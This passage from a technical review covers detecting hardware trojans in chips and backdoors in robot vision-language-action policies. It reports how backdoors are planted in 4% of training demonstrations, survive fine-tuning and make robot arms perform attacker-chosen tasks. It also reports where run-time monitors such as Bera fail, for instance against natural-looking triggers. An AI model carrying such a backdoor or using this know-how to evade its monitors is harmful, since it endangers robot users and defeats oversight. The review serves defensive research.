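| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time (hours) | about 34 | about 23 | about 53 | about 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | about 2 | about 3 | about 5 | about 4 |

The software found every added cell. Steffen Becker, a co-author, told COMPAMED, a medical technology trade fair, that added logic is the most likely form of trojan. The three cells the software missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. That chip had only six replaced cells, so the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is wide, from about 12% to 88%.

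There were 517 false alarms in all, or one for every 6,600 cells. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. The work of checking flagged cells varied greatly between chips. On the 65 nm chip, 10 of the 16 flagged cells were real changes, while on the 28 nm chip only 7 of 367 were. One person can still manage to check 367 pictures, which is far fewer than 1.5 million.

Microscope time was the largest item the team reported, at about 146 hours for the four chips, compared with 14 hours of computing. These figures exclude the time spent preparing the chips and checking the flagged cells. The work also requires a laboratory and people trained in chip preparation. Steffen Becker said a new, better microscope would cost millions of dollars, and he considered the procedure worthwhile only when there is already a concrete suspicion.

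### Why the 28 nm chip was hardest

Part of the difficulty is image quality. Smaller cells appear in less detail under the microscope, and the same dirt covers more of them. On the 28 nm chip, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum. The researchers expected a clean room, a microscope designed for imaging chips, and machine learning to improve the results.

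Another possible explanation is that the cells in the 28 nm library look more alike. The 2023 study could not separate this explanation from the first. If it is right, a better microscope would help less than the researchers hoped.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, tested this with the same images. They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias. To keep dust and noise from affecting the result, they lined up 50 examples of each type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. They then scored the similarity of two types as

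$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of via positions. Two vias count as the same if they lie within half of the technology's minimum feature spacing. For example, two versions of an OR cell had 16 distinct via positions between them and shared 12, which gives a score of 0.75. A score of 1 means that the patterns are identical.

Pairs of equal width but different function scored between 0.35 and 0.373 on average in the three older libraries, and 0.5 in the 28 nm library. Five of these pairs in the 28 nm library scored 1, as did one pair each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries. The closest pair in the 65 nm library scored 0.97. Most of the closest pairs were logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it.

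Dirt and blur alone therefore cannot explain the three misses. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that cleaner images would reduce errors but would not solve the problem, because the cells themselves become harder to tell apart as they shrink. They expect this to get worse in newer processes. That is plausible, but they are extrapolating from four libraries, only one of them at 28 nm.

They also used via positions to search for the original changes and found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first study had missed. False alarms fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip, but rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip. On the 65 nm chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. The older method did well on that chip because it used other visible features, so Dorschel and colleagues suggest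 running both. The new search needed only a laptop, although finding the vias took 20 hours for the 28 nm chip. Moos, Steffen Becker and Christof Paar worked on both studies, and the second team knew where the first had struggled, so the second search was a less demanding test than the original blind one.

Detecting all 24 random replacements is also weak evidence that the method would catch an attacker who chooses which cells to replace. To estimate that risk, Dorschel and colleagues took the ten most similar pairs of cells in each library and calculated how often a swap within each pair would go undetected. Their method missed very few swaps in the 90 nm library, except within the one identical pair. In the 28 nm library, it missed most swaps within the five identical pairs and far fewer within the other five. Every method they tried failed on the identical pair in the 40 nm library.

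Someone who intercepts the design file on its way to the foundry could make such a swap, as could a single foundry employee with access to the files. Dorschel and colleagues showed in the layouts of an open-source processor that a few look-alike swaps could disable the checks that keep ordinary programs out of protected memory. They did not manufacture the altered designs.

Dorschel and colleagues propose that designers identify the look-alike cells once for each library and tell the design software not to use them. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Excluding nine cell types from the 28 nm processor design increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, and affected its timing by 0.047%. They also want the makers of cell libraries to guarantee a minimum visible difference between cell types. How well inspection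 works therefore depends partly on decisions that designers make before manufacture.

Machine learning has not yet done what the Bochum team hoped. In *DEEP-LENS*, Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026) trained a model to turn noisy microscope images into clean layout drawings. It detected changes to layout shapes with over 91% accuracy. Their images covered a square about 156 micrometres across, roughly 0.2% of the chip's area. The measures are not directly comparable, but Puschner and colleagues' software misjudged only about one cell in 3,300 on its worst chip. On a chip with a million cells, a method that was wrong about even a few cells in a hundred would give an inspector tens of thousands of false alarms to check.

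### What one destroyed chip can show about the others

The inspection destroys the chip, so a chip can't be inspected and then used. Steffen Becker nevertheless thought that checking a few randomly selected chips could rule out trojans in a production batch with high probability. This works because a foundry prints every chip in a batch through the same masks. If someone has altered a mask or the file used to make it, every chip will carry the change.

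The reasoning fails when the chips in a delivery are not all the same. Georg Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, warn that infected chips could enter the supply chain even if a trusted factory made the genuine ones. Counterfeiting makes this more plausible. In 2010 US authorities charged a chip broker, VisionTech, with selling fake chips, many of them destined for systems such as high-speed train brakes and the radar of F-16 fighters.

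If a fraction $f$ of a large delivery carries a trojan, the chance that $k$ randomly chosen chips are all clean is $(1-f)^k$. When the trojan is in the masks, $f = 1$ and one chip is enough, provided the inspection detects the change. When someone has swapped 5% of the chips, an inspector has to destroy 59 of them for a 95% chance of including a bad one. At 36 hours per chip, the time for the 28 nm chip, this would take nearly three months of continuous microscope work. If an attacker has replaced only the few chips going to one customer, a random sample of the whole delivery is very unlikely to include any of them.

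Extra samples also help with some errors but not others. Dust lands in different places on different chips, so a second sample will probably reveal a cell that dust hid on the first. But extra samples won't help distinguish two types of cell that look identical.

A method that left the chip intact would avoid the sampling problem. X-ray imaging can do this in principle, but Dorschel and colleagues note that it has so far either required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, or lacked the necessary resolution. Infrared imaging is also too coarse. Engineers can measure an intact chip's power use and timing, but these measurements give only indirect evidence of what is inside.

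### Changes to doping

The main objection to imaging is that an attacker can change a circuit without changing its visible layout. Manufacturers dope silicon by adding small amounts of other elements, which makes it either negative (n-type) or positive (p-type). A transistor depends on having the right type in the right place. In 2013, Becker and colleagues showed that a foundry could create a trojan by changing the doping type in a few existing transistors. This adds no transistors or wires, and every wiring layer looks correct.

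They tested the idea on a design derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The altered version produced numbers that an attacker could guess far more easily, yet it passed both its built-in self-test and NIST's standard tests of randomness. They concluded that optical inspection would not reveal the change, even with a clean chip for comparison. They said a dedicated laboratory set-up might identify the doping, but thought this impractical for a design with millions of transistors.

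A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues replied in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that an electron microscope can show the difference. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the surface, which leaves it positively charged. Electrons from the surrounding silicon flow in to replace them, and the doping determines how large an area can supply them. Points with a plentiful supply look brighter than points with a poor one.

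They tested this on a chip made with a 180 nm process. It contained circuits whose function depended only on their doping. Chip makers can use such circuits to stop competitors from copying a design. An optical microscope showed almost no difference between the circuits, but the electron microscope distinguished all four combinations of doping type and underlying silicon.

So Becker and colleagues were wrong to think that doping was effectively invisible to this kind of inspection, but their point about practicality still partly holds. The inspector has to expose the layer where the wiring meets the transistors, and telling all four combinations apart takes four times the magnification in each direction, and so up to 16 times as many images. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that a small encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates would need 77 images at the lower magnification. At the higher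 one, it would need up to 1,232. Their chip was also several generations older than any in the four-chip study. Twelve years later, Dorschel and colleagues still expected doping-sensitive images of a whole chip to be extremely costly, and left such attacks out of their analysis. The 37 detections in the four-chip study are therefore no evidence that a chip is free of doping changes.

### What the design file has to contain

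The method depends on a file that gives the position and type of every cell, but the file does not have to explain what the circuit does. The files that Puschner and colleagues released contain only each cell's outline and an anonymous label, with a marker for filler cells. This is enough because the comparison only requires information about which cells should look the same. A design house might be able to give an inspector a similarly reduced file and keep the rest of the design secret. That could ease the licensing problems that arose in the GPS and RAMP trials, but this is an inference, and the four-chip study avoided such problems because the chips' designer was on the team.

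The file does have to be complete, since the software cannot check a cell that has no entry. It also has to be free of trojans, because one that a block vendor or design-house employee put into the design will appear in both the file and the chip, and the two will match. Imaging therefore gives its best evidence about wafer fabrication, where Coleman's panel considered alteration much less likely than during design.

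A robot policy has no equivalent file, so anyone inspecting its weights for backdoors has to look for suspicious patterns instead of wrong values.

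## Electrical tests and third-party designs: finding trojans without opening the chip

Inspecting a chip with an electron microscope destroys the chip. Electrical tests leave it usable, so a buyer could in principle test every chip in a delivery. Some tests check for a wrong output, which appears only if the test triggers the trojan. Others check for a small change in power use or timing, which even a dormant trojan may cause. Finding a trojan is harder when an outside company designed the suspect circuit, because the buyer never had a clean version to compare it with.

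### Searching for the trigger

Logic testing, which checks a chip's outputs, can find a short trigger by chance but not a long one. At a million random tests a second, hitting one exact 32-bit value takes about 72 minutes on average, and hitting a 64-bit value takes about 585,000 years. A trigger that needs one exact 32-bit value immediately followed by another is as hard to hit as the 64-bit one. *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) cites trojans with an activation probability of about $6.4 \times 10^{-23}$, which would take some 490 million years to set off at the same rate.

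Engineers who have the design can do better than random tests. They look for internal signals that rarely take a particular value, then work out inputs that produce that value. But a trigger may depend on several such signals at once, and a circuit with 1,000 rare signals has 499,500 possible pairs and about 41 billion possible groups of four. Jain and colleagues describe one team that generated tests only for the simplest triggers, then measured how many complicated ones the same tests set off. This worked better than random testing on small benchmark circuits. Jain and colleagues still conclude that large designs offer an attacker too many choices, and that logic testing cannot find triggers that depend on a sequence of events or on a build-up of electrical charge.

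A designer can also make the rare signals occur more often. *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, describes a proposal by Salmani, Tehranipoor and Plusquellic to add dummy storage elements for this purpose. Suppose a trigger needs four independent signals to be 1 together, and each is 1 only once in 100 steps. The trigger then fires once in 100 million steps. If the extra circuitry raises each signal's frequency to one in ten, the trigger fires once in 10,000 steps. The additions take up chip area, and the designer has to make them before manufacture, so someone who buys a finished chip cannot use this method.

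### Fingerprinting power and timing

A trojan is a physical circuit and draws some current even when its payload is inactive. The UNM slides give the usual formula for a chip's power use:

$$P = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}CV^2 + QV\right) f N + I V$$

Here $V$ is the supply voltage, $C$ the capacitance that the circuit charges, $Q$ the charge lost each time a gate switches, $f$ the clock frequency, $N$ the amount of switching and $I$ the leakage current. Every added gate increases leakage. The trigger circuit also adds switching whenever its inputs change, even if the full trigger condition never occurs. Running the chip at different clock speeds helps separate leakage from switching, because only the first part of the formula depends on $f$.

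Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues turned this into a detection method in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). An inspector takes a few chips, runs a fixed set of tests and records a side channel (a physical by-product of computation, such as power use, heat or electromagnetic emission). The inspector repeats and averages the measurements to remove most of the instrument noise, then takes these chips apart layer by layer to confirm that they match the original masks. Their measurements become the fingerprint of a clean chip, including the normal variation from one chip to the next. The inspector then runs the same tests on all the other chips and flags any whose measurements fall outside that variation.

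Fingerprinting therefore still requires destroying a few chips to inspect them, but it extends the result to all the others. This is useful when only some chips in a delivery are infected, because a small sample could easily miss them.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea by simulating the power use of circuits for two standard encryption methods, AES and RSA. They added trojans that occupied between 10% and 0.01% of the chip, some triggered by a clock count and others by a comparison with a set value. They also varied the simulated manufacturing process by ±2%, ±5% and ±7.5%. Total power use varies too much between clean chips to reveal the smallest trojans, so they looked for combinations of measurements in which clean chips hardly differ. This let them detect trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. They called the results preliminary, and said that finding even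 smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to how designers make chips.

Timing can also serve as a fingerprint, because extra gates and wires slow the signals that pass through them. Jin and Makris, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (2008), simulated an encryption circuit with 64 outputs under 163 test patterns, which gave 10,432 delays for each chip. They condensed these to three numbers per output, drew a boundary around the values from clean chips, and treated any chip outside it as suspect.

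### Why small trojans disappear in the variation

Transistors differ slightly in size and doping from chip to chip, so some chips run faster or leak more current than others. If the power use of clean chips has a standard deviation of 2% and a trojan adds 0.1%, the trojan would shift a chip's power use by only a twentieth of a standard deviation. A threshold low enough to catch half of the infected chips would also reject 48% of the clean ones. Measuring the same chip repeatedly does not help, because the variation comes from the chips rather than the instrument.

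Averaging over many chips helps if all of them carry the trojan, because random differences cancel out while the trojan's effect remains. According to UNM, Ismari and colleagues (2016) used this to compare average signal delays from real chips with a single simulation of the clean design. In the example above, an inspector would need about 3,600 chips to reduce the uncertainty in the average to a third of the trojan's effect, as well as a very accurate figure for what a clean chip should use. Averaging would also hide a trojan present in only a few of the chips.

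Another approach is to measure current at several places on the chip, so that a trojan's current has to stand out only against that of nearby circuitry. The UNM slides describe a test of this by Aarestad and colleagues (2010) on 45 real chips, made by IBM on a 65 nm process. Each chip had an array of 4,000 places where the researchers could switch on an extra current to imitate a trojan. They used nine of these places and ten levels of current, from 8 to 62 microamps, which produced 4,050 sets of measurements with an imitation trojan and 45 without. They flagged a chip if the currents at any two of its four measuring points departed from their usual relationship by more than three standard deviations. The method caught more trojans after the researchers used built-in calibration circuits to correct for differences in the chips' power wiring.

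That test used real silicon, but it was easier than a buyer's task. The researchers could measure each chip with the trojan switched off and use the result as the clean reference, which a buyer cannot do. An artificial current is also easier to control than a complete trojan circuit whose power use changes with its inputs.

Kocabas and Bayrakci argue in *Quantification of Power Based Hardware Trojan Detection Under Realistic Variations* that most studies either model manufacturing variation unrealistically or use large trojans built around counters, even though a tiny trojan can also do serious harm. Detection is harder with newer processes because, according to the UNM slides, variation increases as components shrink, and each component accounts for a smaller share of the total signal as the number of components grows.

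### Sensors inside the chip

Some designers put the measuring instrument on the chip. A ring oscillator is an odd number of inverters connected in a loop, so its output keeps flipping between 0 and 1. The rate of flipping depends on the local supply voltage. Extra circuitry nearby draws current, which lowers that voltage slightly and slows the oscillator. A network of oscillators spread over a chip can reveal small local disturbances that a single measurement of total power would miss. *Experimental Analysis of a Ring Oscillator Network for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Ferraiuolo, Zhang and Tehranipoor, 2012) describes such a network built into a custom chip made on a 90 nm process.

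Pintur (2025), in *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, studied the method on a newer 28 nm process. Pintur measured how the oscillators behaved on that process, then developed a statistical test to separate malicious changes from manufacturing variation. The test classified every clean and every infected device correctly, but Pintur tried it on only one benchmark trojan. The university has placed the full thesis under a two-year embargo, and the public abstract does not give the number of devices, so it is unclear how strong this evidence is. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would extend down to 69% if Pintur tested ten infected devices, and to 96% if Pintur tested a hundred.

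In the same thesis, Pintur tried to find trojans in third-party designs by triggering them. Pintur loaded the designs onto FPGAs, fed them random inputs (fuzzing), and monitored their power use. When a trojan activated, the change in power was statistically significant, so an inspector would not need to notice a wrong output. But random fuzzing proved impractical for finding a rare trigger. Monitoring power does not make random inputs any more likely to hit a 64-bit trigger value, so the odds calculated earlier still apply.

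The oscillators avoid that search, but they need a reference for what a clean device looks like and must be in the design before manufacture. Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn (2025), in *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?*, consider it highly unlikely that a chip maker would change its production for one customer who wanted extra safeguards.

### When no clean reference exists

Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues reviewed several ways to detect trojans without a clean chip to compare against. One group predicted a chip's electromagnetic emissions from its design code, but then the code must be trusted instead of the chip. Another group used temperature sensors to measure a baseline of a device's normal behaviour while it was running. If the trojan is there from the start, that baseline includes its heat.

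A laser method described by Jain and colleagues comes closer to removing the need for a reference. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a laser shone through the back of a chip can show which storage elements are switching at a given frequency. The inspector makes one map during normal operation and another in test mode, when the chip passes a known pattern through all its legitimate storage elements. An element that appears only on the first map is suspect, because the designer's test circuitry does not include it. Researchers demonstrated this on benchmark trojans without knowing what the chip was for. The method misses trojans made only of ordinary logic gates, because they have no storage elements to map.

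Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues concluded that current methods are effective but infeasible for end users, who lack the equipment, expertise and control over the design. Their conclusion is about FPGA buyers, but most of the obstacles they list would also affect buyers of other chips.

### Blocks bought from other companies

According to Faruque and colleagues, third-party design blocks come as circuit code (soft), a netlist (firm) or a finished layout (hard). In each case, the vendor's file is the only version the buyer has.

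The buyer does have a specification, and formal verification can prove mathematically that a block obeys a stated rule, such as that a secret key never reaches a particular output. But as Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues point out, a trojan that breaks none of the stated rules will pass. Some proof tools also examine only a limited number of steps. A tool that checks only the first 100 clock cycles will miss a payload that starts on the 10,000th.

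Structural analysis looks for suspicious parts of the circuit instead. A program converts the netlist into a graph of gates and connections, simulates normal operation and records how often each signal is 1. If that fraction is $p$, the signal's rareness is

$$r = \min(p,\, 1-p)$$

A signal that is 1 half the time scores 0.5, and one that never changes scores 0, so low scores deserve attention. Other measures capture how hard it is to control a signal from the inputs or observe its effect at the outputs. Trigger circuits often score poorly on all of these. Legitimate logic for resets and rare errors can too, so someone still has to examine what the program flags. Published trojan designs have also escaped detection by such programs, including the well-known tools FANCI and VeriTrust.

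Many researchers now train a classifier on these clues. In *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the usual way of testing such classifiers makes them look much better than they are. Trust-Hub is a public collection of trojan benchmarks, and many of its files are the same host circuit with different trojans inserted. If one version goes into the training data and another into the test, the classifier has already been trained on nearly all of the harmless circuitry in the test file.

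The experiment used 16 netlists built from five host circuits, and only 340 of their 49,124 gates belonged to trojans. The classifiers and their settings stayed the same, and only the choice of gates held back for testing changed. The table gives results for random forest and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees. The F1 score combines the share of trojan gates found with the share of flagged gates that belonged to trojans, and a perfect score is 1.

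| Gates held back for testing | F1, random forest | F1, XGBoost | Trojan gates found, random forest | Trojan gates found, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random gates from all circuits | 0.914 | 0.946 | 85% | 94% |
| One whole netlist | 0.636 | 0.732 | 57% | 73% |
| Every version of one host circuit | 0.460 | 0.464 | 39% | 55% |

The last row is closest to a buyer's situation, because a newly purchased block is unlikely to be a variant of something in the training data. In that test the classifiers wrongly flagged 0.31% and 0.74% of harmless gates, which would mean about 3,100 and 7,400 false alarms in a block with a million gates. Most of the useful information was in how the gates were connected. When the random forest used only the seven measures of signal activity, its F1 score was only 0.215 in the easiest test and 0.064 in the hardest.

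Xiao, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that five host circuits are too few to show how large the drop would be in other circuits. But both of these classifiers showed a drop on all five, and the explanation is convincing. Among the hosts with several versions, all but two of the 46,628 harmless gates shared a name with a gate in another version.

Detection is much easier when the inspector knows what kind of trojan to expect. In a 2025 contest run by the design-software company Cadence, entrants had to find ten known types of trojan in netlists without a clean version to compare against. In *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026) wrote rules that search for the characteristic structure of each type, such as a particular chain of storage elements. The rules scored an average of 2.957 out of 3 on the designs that contained trojans, and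 processed all 60 hidden test cases in under a minute. This result provides little evidence about how well the rules would detect other types of trojan, because the researchers wrote them after studying labelled examples of those ten.

Scale is another obstacle. In *ADVERSARIAL*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026) say that modern chips often have hundreds of millions to tens of billions of gates, which makes existing detection methods impractical. They propose a method that needs computation only in proportion to the number of connections, and report that it clearly separated trojan gates from harmless ones in large benchmark designs.

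### Language models that read circuit code

A soft block is text, so a language model can read it much as it reads software. Faruque and colleagues tried this in 2024 with general-purpose models that had no special training for the task. They used 14 infected versions of three small designs (a memory controller, a communication module and an encryption circuit), with 52 to 768 lines of code. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro found all 14 trojans without a false alarm. The researchers then renamed variables, added redundant logic and rearranged the code without changing what it did. Gemini still found all 14, while GPT-4o found 12.

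The models were much less reliable at identifying the right lines. In the original code, 82% to 98% of the lines the two models identified as triggers were correct, but only 32% to 46% of the lines they identified as payloads were. The test included no clean designs, so it could not measure how often the models would report a trojan where there was none. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do considerably better.

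In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test that did include clean designs. They started with about 4,000 clean designs and had GPT-4.1 write four infected versions of each. They removed comments that mentioned trojans and replaced revealing variable names, so that a detector could not succeed by matching keywords. A language model specialised in circuit code then converted each design into a list of numbers, and a separate classifier used the numbers to decide whether the design contained a trojan. On 4,407 test modules, the best variants of this detector reached an F1 score of 0.99 for infected modules and 0.96 for clean ones. GPT-4o, when asked whether each module contained a trojan, reached 0.96 and 0.87.

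The system could also show a reviewer where to look in the code. Trojan lines consistently ranked among the most suspicious 3% to 5%, so a reviewer might need to read only 50 lines of a 1,000-line module. This may be the method's most practical use, since the reviewer can then judge whether those lines have a legitimate purpose.

The headline score needs some caution because about 80% of the modules contained a trojan, a far higher share than in a real collection of purchased blocks. The published figures imply that the best detectors wrongly flagged roughly 4% of clean modules. At that rate, if one block in 1,000 were infected, a buyer who checked 1,000 blocks would get about 40 false alarms for one real trojan. The same language model wrote all of the trojans, so a detector may partly learn that model's coding style. Finally, *TrojanLoC* does not report keeping all versions of a design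 on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the two sets may overlap. Xiao, Xu and colleagues found this problem in Trust-Hub, but its effect here is unknown.

Training a language model on netlists has been less successful. Nader Tehrani and colleagues trained BERT on the contest's labelled examples, and it was only moderately good at locating trojans in the hidden cases. Their hand-written rules did far better. BERT may have done worse partly because netlists have lost most of the names and structure that make circuit code readable.

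### How a purchased block resembles a checkpoint

Judging by what the buyer receives, a downloaded checkpoint seems more like a third-party design block than a chip from a foundry. A company that sends its own design to a foundry knows what should come back. With a block or a checkpoint, the supplier also decided what the product would be, so the buyer has nothing independent to compare it with. A valid file signature would show that nobody had altered the file since the supplier signed it, but not that the supplier was honest.

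Both products are also files, so manufacturing variation does not complicate testing. Power fingerprints, however, are unlikely to reveal a backdoor in a checkpoint. A hardware trojan usually adds circuitry, but a backdoor can consist entirely of changed values in existing weights, in which case the computer carries out the same number of operations as for a clean policy.

Searching for triggers by trial and error is slower for a policy on a real robot than for a chip. If each trial takes a minute, a million trials take nearly two years, whereas the chip tests above take one second. Simulation can speed this up, and researchers have developed more directed searches for triggers in trained models. The Trust-Hub results suggest checking whether the developers of any detector for such models tested it on models unrelated to those used to train it.

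Chip designs and robot policies differ most when the buyer tries to understand what is in the file. An engineer can read a soft block, compare each function with the specification and ask the vendor why a line checks for one particular value. Reading a hard block is much harder, and licensing terms may prevent an outside inspector from seeing even readable code, as happened in the GPS programme. But someone designed the circuit, and each part should have a purpose that the vendor can explain. The developer of a robot policy may be able to explain how training produced its weights, but usually cannot say what a particular weight is for, and no specification lists the correct movement for every possible camera image.

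## Backdoored robot policies: published tests and run-time defences

A buyer can measure what happens inside a robot policy's network while it runs, but cannot read its weights as an engineer reads circuit code. Researchers have built several monitors that use such measurements to look for signs that a trigger has just taken effect, and then raise an alarm or remove the trigger from the camera image. Testing these monitors requires backdoored policies, and the researchers' measurements of those policies also show how serious the threat is.

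### What backdoored policies did in tests

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on three openly available VLAs: OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and $\pi_0$-fast. Most of the tests ran in LIBERO, a simulation benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. The researchers used four sets of ten tasks, called Object, Spatial, Goal and LIBERO-10. The LIBERO-10 tasks are long and have several steps.

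The benchmark includes three backdoors with different payloads. BadVLA makes the robot fail at its task, TabVLA makes the gripper open, and BackdoorVLA, which the researchers devised, makes the robot carry out a different task of the attacker's choosing. For each backdoor, the researchers tampered with only 4% of the training demonstrations. The table gives averages over the four task sets, and the ranges cover different trigger types.

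| Policy | Clean success rate, BackdoorVLA | Attack success rate, BackdoorVLA | Attack success rate, TabVLA | Attack success rate, BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 87.6% | 75.4% | 94.5–97.0% | 98.1–100% |
| SpatialVLA | 61.0% | 51.6% | 73.8–95.0% | 98.3–99.5% |
| $\pi_0$-fast | 75.5% | 48.2% | 93.3–95.3% | 98.7–98.8% |

The near-perfect figures for BadVLA may overstate its success, because Li and colleagues counted every failed task as a successful attack. They acknowledge that policies also fail without an attack. The SpatialVLA policy with the BackdoorVLA implant, for example, completed only 19% of LIBERO-10 tasks when no trigger was present. BadVLA's measure would count the other 81% as successful attacks.

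BackdoorVLA's test was stricter because the robot had to complete the attacker's whole task. It did so in 58.4% of triggered runs on average, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the policy and task set. Some of the low scores reflect weak policies. On LIBERO-10, SpatialVLA completed the attacker's task 21% of the time, about as often as it completed an ordinary one. This suggests that such attacks could become more reliable as policies improve, though the benchmark did not test that.

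The team also ran 200 trials on a real Franka arm controlled by $\pi_0$-fast. BackdoorVLA had an average attack success rate of 50% and a clean success rate of 60%, while TabVLA's attack success rate was 20%. BackdoorVLA is therefore less reliable on a real robot than in simulation, but a 50% attack success rate is still dangerous.

Simple precautions did little against the BackdoorVLA attack on OpenVLA. Adding noise to the images or slightly changing the instruction left the attack success rate at about 76%. Screening the instructions with a language model lowered it to 55%. Adding a warning to perform only normal tasks lowered it to zero, but the robot then completed no normal tasks either.

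A customer also cannot rely on further training to remove a backdoor. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors implanted before a model's release still had average attack success rates of 91.0% in simulation and 79.8% on a real robot arm after fine-tuning on clean data.

### Why detectors for image classifiers do not carry over easily

An image classifier gives one label per image, and a typical backdoor forces one particular wrong label. STRIP, a well-known detector, therefore alters an image in several ways and checks whether the label stays suspiciously constant. A robot policy outputs a short run of movements for each new image rather than a label, and the correct movements change as the arm moves.

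An attacker can also cause a large error without any single movement looking wrong, because small errors can add up. If each command is off by one millimetre in the same direction, the gripper will be 20 centimetres off course after 200 commands unless the policy corrects itself.

A backdoored robot's movements may be entirely normal. *TMT* (2026), which introduces one of the detectors described below, shows a robot arm picking up a knife after being told to put a carrot in a pot. The arm reaches, grasps and lifts as it does in ordinary work, and only the goal is wrong. A detector that looks for jerky or failed movements would find little. Legitimate new tasks cause the opposite problem, because they look unusual without being malicious.

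Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, cite earlier work in which the trigger was the robot's own pose rather than an object or a phrase. A defence that examines only the camera image cannot directly detect a trigger in the instruction or the joint readings.

False alarms also add up over a run. If each check has an independent probability $p$ of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in $Q$ checks is $1-(1-p)^Q$. With $p = 0.1\%$ and 100 checks, almost 10% of clean runs would trigger an alarm. The most useful figure is therefore the share of runs with a false alarm, and the TrustVLA and TMT papers both report it.

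### Bera: erasing suspicious parts of the image

A VLA typically divides each camera image into small square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens pass through many layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention sets how much influence each token has. *When Attention Betrays* (Xuetao Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared attention patterns for clean and triggered images. The patterns looked much the same in the early layers, but in the deeper layers the triggered images shifted attention away from the object the robot was supposed to handle and towards the trigger.

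Their defence, Bera, uses this shift to find the trigger and erase it. The defender must read the tokens and attention values while the policy runs, which is easiest with an open model on the defender's own computer. The defender also needs recordings of successful, trigger-free runs of the robot's actual tasks. The defender doesn't have to retrain the policy, but must train a separate network that fills in missing parts of images.

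Bera first learns what normal tokens look like. It takes about a fifth of the successful runs and calculates the mean $\mu$ of their tokens and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers in a token usually vary together. For each token $b_j$ in a new image, it then calculates

$$s_j = (b_j-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (b_j-\mu)$$

This is a squared distance from the mean that gives less weight to differences that are common in clean images. Bera marks a token as unusual if $s_j$ exceeds a threshold.

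Next, in each of the middle and later layers, it sorts the patches into six groups by how much attention they receive and keeps the group with the highest average. Xuetao Li and colleagues chose six to match the number of joints in the robot's arm, but that number has no obvious connection to how many groups of patches an image should have.

Bera treats a patch as part of a trigger only if it is both unusual and in a high-attention group. It blanks out those patches, fills them in from the rest of the image, and gives the repaired image to the policy. This removes the trigger from the image but leaves the backdoor in the weights.

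The team tested Bera on real robots with two policies, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, on four tasks: grasping a drink can, lifting a cube, pulling out a tissue and shaking hands. For the main results, the trigger covered 10% of the camera view, and each combination of policy and task had 30 trials. The robot performed the attacker's unsafe action in 224 of 240 triggered trials without a defence and in 16 of 240 with Bera (counts converted from percentages). Clean success fell only slightly, from 204 to 199 of 240. Of six other methods, DeDe did best on most tasks. It hides random parts of the image instead of looking for the trigger, and it still left attack success rates between 20% and 63%.

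The robot sometimes failed its task even when the attack was stopped. With DexGraspVLA and Bera, it completed its original task in 74% of triggered trials, compared with 86% of clean ones. The attack succeeded in about 8% of triggered trials, so in roughly 17% the robot neither completed its original task nor did what the attacker wanted.

The comparison with normal tokens appears to be the most important part of Bera. Xuetao Li and colleagues replaced each part with a cruder version and scored each resulting system by averaging its clean success rate and the share of attacks it prevented. The full system scored 87.5. The score fell to 78.8 without the attention filter, to 68.3 when Bera blanked out the patches without filling them in, and to 57.5 without the comparison.

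Bera was less effective against a trigger that looked as if it belonged in the scene. This is a serious weakness, because an attacker who wants to avoid notice has good reason to choose an ordinary object. The paper does not report a false-alarm rate. It also does not report how much time Bera adds to each decision, so it is hard to judge whether Bera could keep up with a fast robot.

Erasing objects from the image could also cause collisions. If the trigger is a physical object, it remains on the table after Bera removes it from the image, and the policy may move the arm straight through that space. The same could happen without an attacker if Bera mistakenly erases a harmless but unfamiliar object. This is an inference from Bera's design, not a measured result.

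### TrustVLA: checking internal signals before repairing the image

Several of the same researchers then built a defence, *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), that decides whether anything is wrong before it alters the camera image. It assumes that the user runs a downloaded checkpoint without changing its weights, but can read the network's internal values, edit the camera images and record a few clean runs where the robot will work. It needs no examples of triggered behaviour and no information about the trigger.

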